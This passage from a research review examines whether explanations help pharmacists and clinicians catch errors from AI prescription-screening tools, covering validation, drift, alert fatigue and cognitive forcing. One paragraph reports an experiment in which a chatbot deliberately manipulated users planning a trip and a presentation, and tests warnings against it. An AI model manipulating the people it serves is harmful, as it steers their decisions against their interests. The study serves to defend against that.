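Suppose a tool rejects 100 prescriptions, 20 of them wrongly, and 12 of those 20 mistakes come from outdated blood tests. If the explanation lists only the patient's age and creatinine, all 100 rejections pass the pharmacist's check, and 20% of them are wrong. If it also gives the date of the test, a pharmacist who always looks for a newer one can find the 12. Eight of the remaining 88 rejections, or 9%, are still wrong. The date doesn't help the pharmacist catch these eight, which might come from a wrong weight or another country's dose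 limit.

The antidepressant experiment is weak evidence for this idea. When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored 0.327 if they saw prescribing rules, which they could compare with the recommended drug, and 0.262 if they saw a list of patient facts. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment did not test checkability.

Some studies report that explanations helped. Nagendran and colleagues describe research on chest X-rays in which explanations improved the accuracy of clinicians who were not specialists in the task. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but some of its comparisons are with the Centor score, a simple points system for sore throats, so they mix the effect of the explanation with that of the AI. Participants recommended a confirmatory test for 51% of negative cases when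 they saw the contribution of each feature, compared with 30% when they saw the Centor score. There was no significant difference between the types of explanation.

The share of mistakes clinicians catch varies far more between tasks than between explanations. Medical students resisted 36% of false alerts, intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of extreme doses, and pharmacists resisted 77% to 86% of wrong advice about pills. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Clinicians' existing knowledge, or what they can see at a glance, appears to matter more than how the tool's advice is explained.

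### How far the experiments carry over to prescription screening

| Study | Participants and task | Did it compare explained with unexplained advice? | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students, prescribing for invented patients | No | Followed 64% of false alerts and missed 78% of unflagged errors |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians, choosing antidepressants | Yes | Chose worse drugs than without advice; no explanation clearly protected them |
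| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 intensive-care doctors, setting doses | Yes | Not measured |
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive-care doctors, setting doses in a mock ward | No | Stopped 83% of unsafe doses |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* | Clinicians, deciding with three levels of explanation | Yes | Acceptance only |
| Lester and colleagues | 30 pharmacists, matching pills to a picture | It compared check marks with and without a histogram | Resisted 77% to 83% of wrong approvals and 81% to 86% of wrong rejections |
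| Digital Health Insights | Physicians and laypeople, diagnosing skin lesions | Yes | Laypeople lost more accuracy with written reasons (21%) than without (15%) |

The students' task was close to screening, because they had to find a medicine that did not suit the patient, but their study did not vary the explanation. The antidepressant and intensive-care experiments did vary it, but their participants chose a drug or dose, whereas a screening pharmacist starts with the doctor's choice and needs a reason to challenge it. The 2023 chemotherapy study by Naiseh and colleagues used a screening task and varied the explanation. It found that explanations did not help clinicians recognise wrong verdicts, but it had only 41 participants.

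The experiments also differ from a working pharmacy in how often the advice is wrong. Between a fifth and a half of their advice was wrong, usually because the researchers needed enough mistakes to study. If a real tool is wrong less often, clinicians may check it less, and Lyell and colleagues note that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. Many existing tools instead produce too many unnecessary alerts. In the Korean hospitals, most alerts required no intervention, and clinicians who see many such alerts learn to dismiss them. With these tools, an explanation might be most useful for persuading a tired pharmacist not to dismiss the one serious alert, but hardly any of the experiments tested this.

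A direct test would give pharmacists real prescriptions with some wrong verdicts from the tool, including a few based on outdated results, and compare three kinds of explanation: the verdict alone, a SHAP chart, and the values with their dates. The test would need to be larger than the pill experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 64% to 50% in how often pharmacists accept wrong verdicts, researchers would need about 190 decisions on wrong verdicts for each kind of explanation, and more if each pharmacist made several of those decisions. The claim that the histogram protects against wrong approvals is based on 30 per group.

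## Would a well-tested tool still need to explain itself?

If explanations do little to help clinicians catch a tool's mistakes, a hospital might do better to make sure the tool makes few. Validation tests this by running the tool on prescriptions outside its training data and comparing its verdicts with a reliable standard. Internal validation uses prescriptions from the hospital that developed the tool, and external validation uses prescriptions from elsewhere. Researchers disagree about whether a tool with good results still needs to explain itself. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

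### The case for testing over explanation

Doctors prescribe many drugs without fully knowing how they work, because the drugs have proved effective. Blackman and Veerapen quote paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and many antidepressants as examples from the side of the debate that holds that a well-tested tool needs no explanation. By the same reasoning, a pharmacist could rely on a screening tool whose verdicts had proved right in careful tests, even if nobody could say how it reached them.

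Babic, Gerke and colleagues make a similar comparison in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know that a regulator approved it and that other experts scrutinise and use it. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask for well-designed clinical trials of at least some of the riskier AI tools, because what matters is how a tool performs in actual use. They would not make explanations a strict requirement.

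They also think that explanations have drawbacks. A post-hoc chart gives clinicians "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the tool works. It can also confuse an investigation into what went wrong in the tool, for example if the woman on dabigatran had a stroke after a wrong rejection. A chart that gives renal function a share of 0.50 only approximates the classifier. The tool may also contain several models, such as one that infers why she takes the drug and another that scores the order, and investigators would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

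Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach much the same conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to bring trust, transparency or less bias to decisions about individual patients, and that rigorous internal and external validation is a more direct way to achieve those goals. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues consider accuracy a sufficient reason to rely on a tool for current patients. They think the best reason to want a causal explanation is that it could improve care for future patients.

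Some of these arguments are weaker for prescriptions than for X-rays. Babic and colleagues object to post-hoc explanations, not to models that people can read directly. Like Rudin, they accept that complex models may have little advantage on well-structured data, which is most of what a screening tool receives. The loss of accuracy they worry about is most likely with images and genetic sequences.

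Blackman and Veerapen offer a mathematical argument that applies to any kind of data. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can't outperform the best model overall. This is true, but the two may perform equally well, and nobody knows which model is best. Developers have to find a good one with limited data, and requiring explainability can make that easier if it rules out absurd models.

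### Errors that remain after validation

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, defend explanation, starting from a comparison with laboratory tests. A doctor knows in general how a creatinine test works but can't explain why one particular sample gave 130 µmol/L. A global explanation could give clinicians the same general understanding of an AI tool. A local explanation offers the reasons for a particular result, which a laboratory test does not. Amann and colleagues think global explanations may be enough for some uses, but that others will regularly need local ones as a safeguard.

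Their main argument is that even a fully validated tool makes errors. Random errors come from noise or recording mistakes in the data. Systematic errors arise when the patients in the training data differ from those the tool now screens. Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors, because a clinician who disagrees with the tool can check whether the facts it used make clinical sense. The two types can be hard to tell apart, as the old creatinine result shows. The error looks random to a pharmacist who sees it once, but if the tool never receives results from one laboratory, it will make the same error for every patient tested there.

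Amann and colleagues conclude that performance alone is enough only where explanation is impossible. This seems too strong, given how little explanations have improved decisions in experiments. They give the example of a model developed at Mount Sinai hospital that seemed to identify high-risk patients from their X-rays, but had learned to recognise the machine that the hospital used for patients in intensive care. They point out that explanation methods let developers find such shortcuts before a tool goes into clinical testing. But the model's performance also collapsed when people used it outside Mount Sinai, so external validation would have stopped it too, although an explanation would help its developers find out why it failed.

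Validation on past records can miss errors that arise from how those patients were treated. Blackman and Veerapen describe a model that counted asthma as protective against severe pneumonia. Patients with asthma did do better in the records, because doctors had treated them aggressively in intensive care. Defenders of opaque models reply that the model correctly predicted outcomes under standard care, and that nobody should have expected it to show who needs care most.

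A tool that predicts bleeding on dabigatran could go wrong in the same way. If pharmacists had watched patients with weak kidneys closely and acted early, few of those patients would have bled, and the tool would learn that weak kidneys carry little risk of bleeding. It would pass a test on records from that hospital or any other with the same habits. Patients would be in danger once pharmacists trusted the tool and stopped watching them closely. A model that people can read would reveal the strange rule before anyone used it. A clinical trial might also reveal it, but possibly only after some patients had bled.

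### Does the test result apply here, and who answers for the decision?

Critics in Blackman and Veerapen's review point out another weakness in the comparison with drugs. A drug's effect often carries over from a trial to ordinary care, whereas a model's performance can drop in another hospital in the same city. In one hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many eye photographs unusable for a model that had outperformed specialists during development.

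Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data, just as they would compare the patient with the participants in a drug trial. The developers would have to describe their data, but the tool would not have to explain each verdict. The reply works for characteristics such as age and diagnosis. The woman on dabigatran would probably pass such a comparison, since women of about 80 with atrial fibrillation are common in hospital records. But her latest blood test is in a system that the tool can't read, and no description of the training data would show this.

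The other main objection concerns responsibility. A doctor or pharmacist has to justify the final decision, and some of the publications in the review argue that nobody can do this responsibly without knowing what the tool's verdict depended on. One says that a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with an unexplained verdict may have no rational way to resolve the conflict. Amann and colleagues also worry that doctors will practise defensively, following the tool to avoid blame. Blackman and Veerapen disagree that opacity prevents due diligence, and compare using such tools with using clinical practice guidelines. They also point out that many of the objections are to tools that decide alone, and that a clinician can use an opaque tool as one source among several.

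### Reasons a pharmacist can check without the model

In prescribing, many of these conflicts are easy to resolve. A pharmacist who doubts a "reject" for dabigatran can take the woman's age, weight and latest creatinine from her record, calculate a clearance of 39 mL/min and compare it with the label. The pharmacist can then use that calculation to justify the decision to the doctor, the patient or a court, without knowing how the tool produced its result.

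This weakens the claim that responsible use always requires an explanation, but a bare verdict still isn't enough, because the pharmacist has to know where to look. Seven checks apply to a dabigatran order, from indication to history. If each took a minute, 50 flags with no explanation would take almost six hours to resolve, compared with 50 minutes if each flag identified the right check. A more accurate tool would raise fewer needless flags, but the pharmacist would still have to search for the reason behind each flag it did raise.

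If the stated reason is true, the pharmacist can act on it even if it isn't why the tool raised the flag. But if the tool gives the woman's kidneys as the reason and her clearance turns out to be 39, the pharmacist can safely dismiss the flag only if the kidneys were the tool's sole reason. An unfaithful reason is most dangerous when the pharmacist finds that it is false, because the real problem may still be there.

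Other flags can't be checked this way. A classifier may give a high score to a combination of drug, department and blood tests that breaks no rule, and the pharmacist may find nothing wrong with the order. The tool's record is then the best guide. If pharmacists in the same hospital had changed 70% of the orders with such flags, a call to the doctor would be worthwhile, but at 5% it probably wouldn't be. For these flags, the case for testing over explanation is convincing.

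Babic and colleagues make an exception for tools that decide who gets a scarce resource, such as a dialysis machine. They think the model in such a tool should be readable from the outset, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate, because people need to see that the process is fair. They do not discuss pharmacies, but pharmacists' time is also scarce, and the French hybrid tool was a candidate for rationing it. By their standard for dialysis, the patients who would lose a pharmacist's review have a claim to a readable rule.

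Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, take a position between the two camps. Explanations take time to design and read, so they are most worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences or when a tool has not yet been shown to work well. Both are often true in medicine. Once there is sufficient evidence that a tool works well, explanations may not be worth the effort. Markus and colleagues also stress that explanations can't guarantee that a tool is safe or fair, and recommend external validation and reports on data quality alongside them.

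Few screening tools have been shown to reduce harm to patients. The evaluation of the Korean anticoagulant tool, for example, did not measure bleeds or strokes. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues, citing a systematic review of medication safety software, warn that better alert figures often do not lead to less harm.

### What performance figures hide

*Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning* (King, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) has enough data to show what a test result means for a single order. It covers 5,804,192 medication orders from a university hospital in Chicago between 2006 and 2011. Clinicians voided 28,695 of these orders (0.5%), meaning they withdrew them and marked them as mistakes. The researchers trained several models to predict which orders clinicians would void, then tested them on a fifth of the data.

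The models looked similar on the usual summary figure, the AUROC. The best one, which combined many small decision trees, scored 0.80, and the simplest scored 0.75. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) separated them much more clearly. It averages the PPV over all levels of sensitivity, so it falls when a tool raises many false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.005 here, the share of voided orders, and a perfect model would score 1. The simplest model scored 0.02 and the best one 0.06, so the best was almost three times as good by this measure but still poor.

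At a PPV of 10%, the best model caught about 20% of the voided orders. The table applies these two percentages to the whole dataset as an illustration. King and colleagues do not report this calculation.

| | Orders | Voided | Share voided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 5,804,192 | 28,695 | 0.49% |
| Flagged | about 57,400 | about 5,740 | 10% |
| Not flagged | about 5,746,800 | about 22,960 | 0.40% |

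A flagged order is about 20 times as likely as a randomly picked order to be one that a clinician voided. A safety team looking for mistakes to study would therefore need to read about ten flagged orders to find one, instead of about 200 orders picked at random. King and colleagues suggest this use, but they do not consider the model good enough for alerts in practice, because nine out of ten would be false.

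Clinicians learn almost nothing from the absence of a flag, since it lowers the chance of a voided order only from 0.49% to 0.40%. A supplier could still make it sound impressive by stating, accurately, that clinicians let stand 99.6% of unflagged orders, but they also let stand 99.5% of all orders.

The real error rates are unknown. Earlier chart reviews found that 60% to 80% of voided orders were true errors. Voiding was also optional, so errors that nobody noticed or marked count as correct orders in this dataset. The 0.40% figure is the share of unflagged orders that somebody voided, and the share that were wrong could be higher or lower.

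Performance figures can also change when a tool moves to another hospital, even if the tool works as before. The imaginary tool with a sensitivity of 75% and a PPV of 30% flags 15 of the 20 wrong prescriptions in every 1,000, along with 35 correct ones. In a hospital where only five in 1,000 are wrong, it would flag about four of those and still flag about 35 correct ones, so its PPV would fall to about 10%. A pharmacist who had read "30%" in the supplier's brochure might wrongly conclude that the tool was broken.

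### When the tool raises no alert

A tool gives no alert far more often than it gives any other verdict, and nobody explains it. Software could draw a SHAP chart for a low score as easily as for a high one, but no pharmacist would read 950 charts to learn why 950 prescriptions had passed. What the pharmacist can know is how much the absence of a flag lowers the risk. If p is the share of wrong prescriptions overall and s is the sensitivity, then

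share wrong among unflagged = p × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − p × s ÷ PPV).

The top of the fraction is the share of prescriptions that are wrong and missed, and the bottom is the share that get no flag. Here is the result for three tools, each with its own definition of "wrong":

| Tool | Wrong overall | Sensitivity | PPV | Wrong among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues' model (order voided) | 0.49% | 20% | 10% | 0.40% |
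| Imaginary tool (prescription wrong) | 2% | 75% | 30% | 0.53% |
| Strasbourg classifier (pharmacist intervened) | 12.7% | 46% | about 70% | 7.5% |

King and colleagues' model has the lowest share in the last column, even though it misses four out of five voided orders, because voided orders were rare to begin with. A low error rate among unflagged prescriptions is therefore no evidence that a tool works, and a clinician should compare it with the rate for all prescriptions. The imaginary tool does best by that comparison, since the risk is about three-quarters lower for unflagged prescriptions than for all prescriptions.

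The formula gives an average for all orders, but the risk for one patient depends on what the tool examines. King and colleagues' model used the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, the type of clinician, the time, and the content of the order. It did not use medical history, blood tests or other drugs. Orders written by students and orders with a missing dose unit were among its strongest signs of trouble. A missing unit probably meant that the clinician had not used one of the system's standard templates. If an experienced doctor had ordered dabigatran for the woman from a standard template, the model would probably have given the order a low score whatever the state of her kidneys. The lack of a flag would have shown little more than that the doctor had filled in the order in the usual way.

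Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that this kind of reassurance is hard to resist because it is never put into words. When a prescription goes through without interruption, the pharmacist has no recommendation to question. They expect the harm to build up gradually across many patients, so that no single missed check stands out. They also worry that pharmacists will lose the skill of checking prescriptions if they seldom use it, and will not know who is accountable when the tool lets through an order that harms a patient. These are predictions, but the arithmetic supports the editorial's advice not to treat silence as a sign that a prescription is correct.

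A list of the checks the tool did and did not complete would help the pharmacist see what work remained. It might read, "Interactions, duplication and allergy: no problem found. Kidney function: not checked, no weight on record." A rule-based tool can easily produce an exact list. A classifier does not run separate checks, so its developers can list only the inputs it received.

### How a tool can get worse without anyone noticing

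Test results describe the tool and the hospital at the time of the test, but drift sets in as practice changes. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite evidence from AI tools in clinical use that drift commonly lowers performance and can go undetected unless somebody looks for it. Most of that evidence comes from tools for diagnosis and risk prediction, so the editorial's claim that screening tools behave similarly is an inference. It is reasonable because new drugs and new limits affect prescriptions directly. For example, a classifier trained before a hospital adopted a new anticoagulant would have had no past orders for that drug to learn from.

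The editorial also describes how a change in the way people work with the tool can alter results even if the data stay the same. If pharmacists come to rely on the tool and make fewer interventions of their own, the hospital's records will contain fewer of the examples that a classifier learns from. The next version would then learn to classify more orders as acceptable.

Worse performance can even look like an improvement. Suppose a laboratory changes its software, and the imaginary tool stops receiving blood test results for a third of patients. It treats the missing results as normal and stops raising flags for those patients.

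| Per 1,000 prescriptions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 50 | 33 |
| Wrong prescriptions flagged | 15 | 10 |
| PPV | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong prescriptions missed | 5 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% |

Pharmacists would see a third fewer alerts, and the remaining alerts would be as good as before, but the tool would miss twice as many errors. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues point out that hospitals often take a drop in alerts as a sign of safer care.

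To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase from the prescriptions themselves, the hospital would need to review about 2,000 unflagged ones, which few pharmacies could do often. Counting how often each input is missing takes much less work. If the share of patients without a recent creatinine rose by about 33 percentage points over a weekend, the count would show it on Monday morning. It would not reveal a slower change, such as a gradual shift in how doctors prescribe, so the hospital would still need to review some unflagged prescriptions.

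Someone also has to be responsible for monitoring the tool. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the supplier and the IT department maintain the tool, while the medication safety team is accountable for the results but lacks the access or authority to oversee it. They recommend naming an owner, setting explicit limits for performance and drift, and agreeing in advance on criteria for intervening or retraining the model.

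Retraining reduces drift but makes older test results less relevant. The Montréal researchers retrained their model every month, so a pharmacist who used it in August was using a later version than the one colleagues had rated in April. The review *Explainable AI in healthcare* (not the interview study on doctors' trust, which has the same title) defines accountability as the ability to trace every decision to a specific version of the model. Without a version number on each verdict, a hospital that discovered a fault in one version could not work out which patients it had affected.

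### What a clinician should know about the tool as a whole

A supplier or hospital can put the main facts about a tool on one page, often called a model label. A drug's package insert is a precedent. Blackman and Veerapen's review mentions it as an example of useful information that does not explain a mechanism. The table shows what a model label might contain for an invented tool that screens the dabigatran order.

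| Fact | Invented entry | What it means for the woman on dabigatran |
|---|---|---|
| Checks it runs | Dose, kidney function, interactions, duplication, allergy | If her doctor forgot to prescribe any anticoagulant, the tool would not notice |
| Patients and drugs it omits | Children, patients on dialysis, medicines bought without a prescription | It can't warn about the ibuprofen she takes for her knees |
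| What it does when data are missing | Skips the kidney check if there is no weight or creatinine, without an alert | No alert may mean that nobody has checked her kidneys |
| Which blood test it uses | The latest one it has received, whatever its age | The creatinine of 130 may be out of date |
| Local sensitivity | Found 15 of 20 errors in a review of 1,000 prescriptions at this hospital | It missed a quarter of the errors in the review |
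| Version and last update | Version 4.2, March 2026, limits from the EU label | A later change to the label would not be in the tool |
| Who monitors drift | A named medication safety pharmacist, every month | The pharmacist knows whom to tell about the old blood test |

The tool's sensitivity should be reported with the counts behind it. Catching 15 of 20 errors is a sensitivity of 75%, but with so few errors the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Babic and colleagues would also let clinicians change the inputs and see how the output changes, which they think builds more trust than a post-hoc explanation. The clinicians in the chemotherapy study asked for the same feature.

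Indirect evidence for labels comes from focus groups in Montréal, where most pharmacists unknowingly preferred the less accurate kind of prediction. One line on a label would have corrected this if the pharmacists had read it. Researchers would have to give a label to some pharmacists and not to others, and count how many wrong verdicts each group accepted, to find out whether labels improve decisions.

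The label's entry about blood tests is the most useful one for the invented patient. A local explanation with a date would warn the pharmacist only about her result, but the label applies to every patient, including those for whom the tool raises no alert.

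## When and how should the explanation reach a busy clinician?

Clinicians override most medication alerts, closing the alert and leaving the order unchanged. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, covered 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8%, and rates in single studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The usual cause is alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts after seeing too many unhelpful ones. A clinician with this habit may close an alert before reading any explanation in it.

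### What an override rate shows

Suppose two hospitals each get 100 alerts, 20 of them serious, and clinicians in both override 80. In the first hospital, they override the 80 needless alerts and act on all 20 serious ones. In the second, they override 64 needless alerts and 16 serious ones. Both hospitals have an override rate of 80%, but only the overrides in the second put patients at risk.

Few researchers separate these two situations. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Three reported whether overrides were appropriate, and only one defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Ray and colleagues suggest measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate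 responses from an earlier baseline, though they say this still needs testing.

The remedy for overrides depends on their cause. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which interaction alerts had the highest rate of wrong overrides but not the highest rate of overrides. Tired clinicians would probably have ignored all types of alert about equally, so these clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions. If so, stating that danger more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts.

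Some overrides are right because of the patient's history. An allergy alert is a false alarm if the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for such alerts. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of anti-inflammatory painkillers. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken such a drug before and about 4% for the others. Earlier use is a good reason to doubt an allergy entry but a poor reason to dismiss a kidney warning, since the woman on dabigatran could have taken it safely for years and still bled once her kidneys failed.

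### Content and layout of an alert

The 20 Australian junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described several ways an alert can fail: they sometimes did not notice it, dealt with it by a mental shortcut, or found that it took too much effort to understand.

Severity levels are meant to get the serious alerts noticed. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a specialist hospital's system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions with a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a reminder. The three levels covered different problems, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the label, but they suggest that an alert moved to the lowest level would have almost no effect.

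The highest level has dangers too. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. The alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. A gap in dabigatran treatment raises the risk of clots, so the doctor should be able to override the flag.

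Patient data can make an alert more relevant if the rule behind it is right. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists judged the content of 112 of 647 alerts (17.3%) to be wrong. Of the 25 faulty alerts about kidney function, 22 applied a limit for low-dose aspirin. A pharmacist can challenge such a limit more easily if the alert links to its source.

*Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* recommends describing the problem in fewer than ten words, putting the unsafe event, its causes and its severity at the top, and placing background behind a link. *Alerts for community pharmacist-provided medication therapy management* adds that colour should come with a signal word, because some users can't distinguish the colours. Both papers base their recommendations on usability problems, so they are better evidence of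 what clinicians can read quickly than of what prevents harm.

An alert should also suggest an action, but the wording matters. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites a study in which clinicians agreed with an AI tool more often when it gave instructions than when it described its findings neutrally. If the tool rejected a prescription by mistake, "Stop dabigatran" would therefore make the doctor more likely to agree. "Repeat creatinine or choose another anticoagulant" gives the doctor a choice, and repeating the test would expose the outdated result. The alert can state the consequence briefly, as in "drug may build up and cause bleeding".

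### Advice before or after the pharmacist decides

A tool can show its verdict from the start or wait until the clinician has decided. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) compared these two timings in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, a study of 50 licensed American pharmacists. The task was pill recognition, not prescription screening, as in the Michigan group's earlier experiment with a histogram.

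Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles without help, 100 with the AI's advice visible from the start, and 100 with advice that appeared only if the pharmacist's decision contradicted it. This delayed advice came with a message asking the pharmacist to confirm or change the decision. The order of the three blocks varied between pharmacists. The researchers chose pictures on which the AI was right about 79% of the time, well below its usual 98.5%. After each bottle with AI help, the pharmacists learned whether their decision and the AI's advice had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

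| | Average size of the change in trust | Change when the AI wrongly rejected a correct pill |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the start | 6.1 points | −16.0 |
| Advice afterwards, AI disagreed and interrupted | 15.8 points | −18.1 |
| Advice afterwards, AI agreed and stayed silent | 2.8 points | −10.8 |

Timing made little difference overall. The average change was 6.1 points with advice from the start and 5.6 with advice afterwards, and the difference was not statistically significant. Large differences appeared only when the researchers separated interruptions from silent agreement. They treat that comparison as exploratory because the pharmacists' own decisions determined each bottle's group. Trust rose by about 3 points after a right prediction and fell by about 16 after a wrong one.

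The artificial error rate probably explains much of the annoyance. The published counts imply that the AI interrupted about 1,030 times and was wrong in about 840 of those cases, because the pharmacists were usually right. At its normal accuracy, and with the same rate of human error, it would be right in nearly four out of five interruptions, and pharmacists might react differently to it. The counts are uncertain, though, because those for the two types of AI error don't match the stated design and may be mislabeled.

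The paper does not report how many errors the pharmacists caught under each timing, so it can't show which timing is safer. Kim and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on this. Physicians diagnosed more accurately when advice came after their own judgement, but veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first.

### Making clinicians think first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they can accept a computer's answer. One form requires clinicians to decide before they see the advice. Others make them wait or write a reply.

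In the preprint *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a language model either before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who diagnosed first scored 82%, not a significant difference. Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored with ordinary references. For the final diagnosis and next steps, consulting the model first was significantly better, by 8.9%. Diagnosing first took 57 seconds longer per case (688 seconds against 631), a difference that became significant only after the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. The physicians did not seem to mind the extra step, as about 95% of both groups would use the tool in their daily work. But the model's answers alone scored at least as high as either group, and the researchers had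 not planted errors in them, so the trial provides little evidence on whether physicians would resist wrong advice.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases to assess with ChatGPT's recommendations, and planted serious errors in three of those recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The warning could be read at a glance and did not require a reply. Because the same physicians saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, the trial can't separate their effects.

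A warning without a required reply also did best in *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment outside medicine. A chatbot used manipulative techniques on 150 people who were planning a trip and a presentation. Warnings during the conversation lowered the rate at which people followed its advice from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they did not do detectably better than people who got no warning. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

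An older experiment shows the trade-off more clearly because it reports the results for wrong advice separately. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 laypeople to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds for the advice or click for it.

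| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found it when the AI was right (calculated from the averages) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. They helped people resist wrong advice, though people with no AI still did much better on meals where the AI was wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also reduced reliance on right advice, as the last row suggests. People rated the forcing designs as more complex and trusted and liked them slightly less, though the differences in trust and liking could be due to chance.

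### Weighing brevity against friction

Forcing raised the share of correct decisions by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the advice was right. On these figures, it would produce more correct decisions only if more than about one verdict in five were wrong. This rough estimate is based on laypeople's decisions about meals, and it treats a missed bleed and a needless telephone call as equal mistakes. Still, it suggests that the best amount of friction depends on the verdict. For the imaginary tool with a positive predictive value of 30%, 70% of flags are wrong but only about 0.5% of unflagged prescriptions are.

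Limiting the wait to flagged prescriptions also saves time. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 50 flags would take a pharmacist 25 minutes, while waiting on all 1,000 prescriptions would take more than eight hours. However, if 70% of the tool's flags are wrong, pharmacists may already dismiss too many of them, and forcing them to wait is meant to keep them from accepting too many.

Friction can also bias clinicians towards accepting the AI's verdict, for example when accepting takes one click but overriding requires a justification. *SimClinician* (2025) found that even a small extra step for overrides moved simulated decisions towards the AI's recommendation. A fairer design for a serious flag would have the pharmacist confirm the date of the creatinine result before either accepting or overriding the verdict.

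Deciding before seeing the AI's output may have a benefit outside the pharmacy. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's dislike of AI help with diagnosis disappeared when the doctor had formed an independent judgement first.

The evidence doesn't support one rule for every flag. A hospital could reasonably use brief flags for most problems and, for a few high-risk drugs, try asking pharmacists to decide before they see the tool's verdict. It could then compare how many right and wrong verdicts its pharmacists accept under each design. It would also need to measure how long they take, because pharmacists under pressure may enter any answer to reach the next screen.

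### A layered screen for the dabigatran order

Suppose a European hospital's rule-based tool has the woman's creatinine of 130 µmol/L but never received the newer result of 85. The screen could show two layers of the explanation at once and keep the rest one click away, except for the notice about the missing newer result, which belongs at the top.

| Layer | What the screen shows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
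| Verdict and its type | "REJECT, high severity. Dabigatran: clearance below the EU kidney limit." Type: rule broken | Evidence for short text and severity levels, mostly from usability research and observation. Naming the type is a judgement |
| Decisive fact | "Clearance 25 mL/min, limit 30. Creatinine 130 µmol/L, measured three weeks ago." | Usability evidence for putting the cause at the top. Showing the date is a judgement, supported by the false alerts from outdated results in the Korean pilot |
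| Source of the limit | A link to the dabigatran section of the EU label | Judgement, supported by the share of alerts that pharmacists found wrong in content |
| What would change the verdict | "Creatinine of 109 µmol/L or less", with a box for a newer value | Clinicians in the chemotherapy design sessions asked for what-if tests. That these catch errors is a judgement |
| Missing data | "No newer creatinine received. Medicines bought without a prescription: unknown." | Judgement |
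| Confidence and tool details | On request: version, local test results, who monitors the tool | Usability evidence for keeping background on request. Hiding confidence is a judgement, and the evidence is divided |

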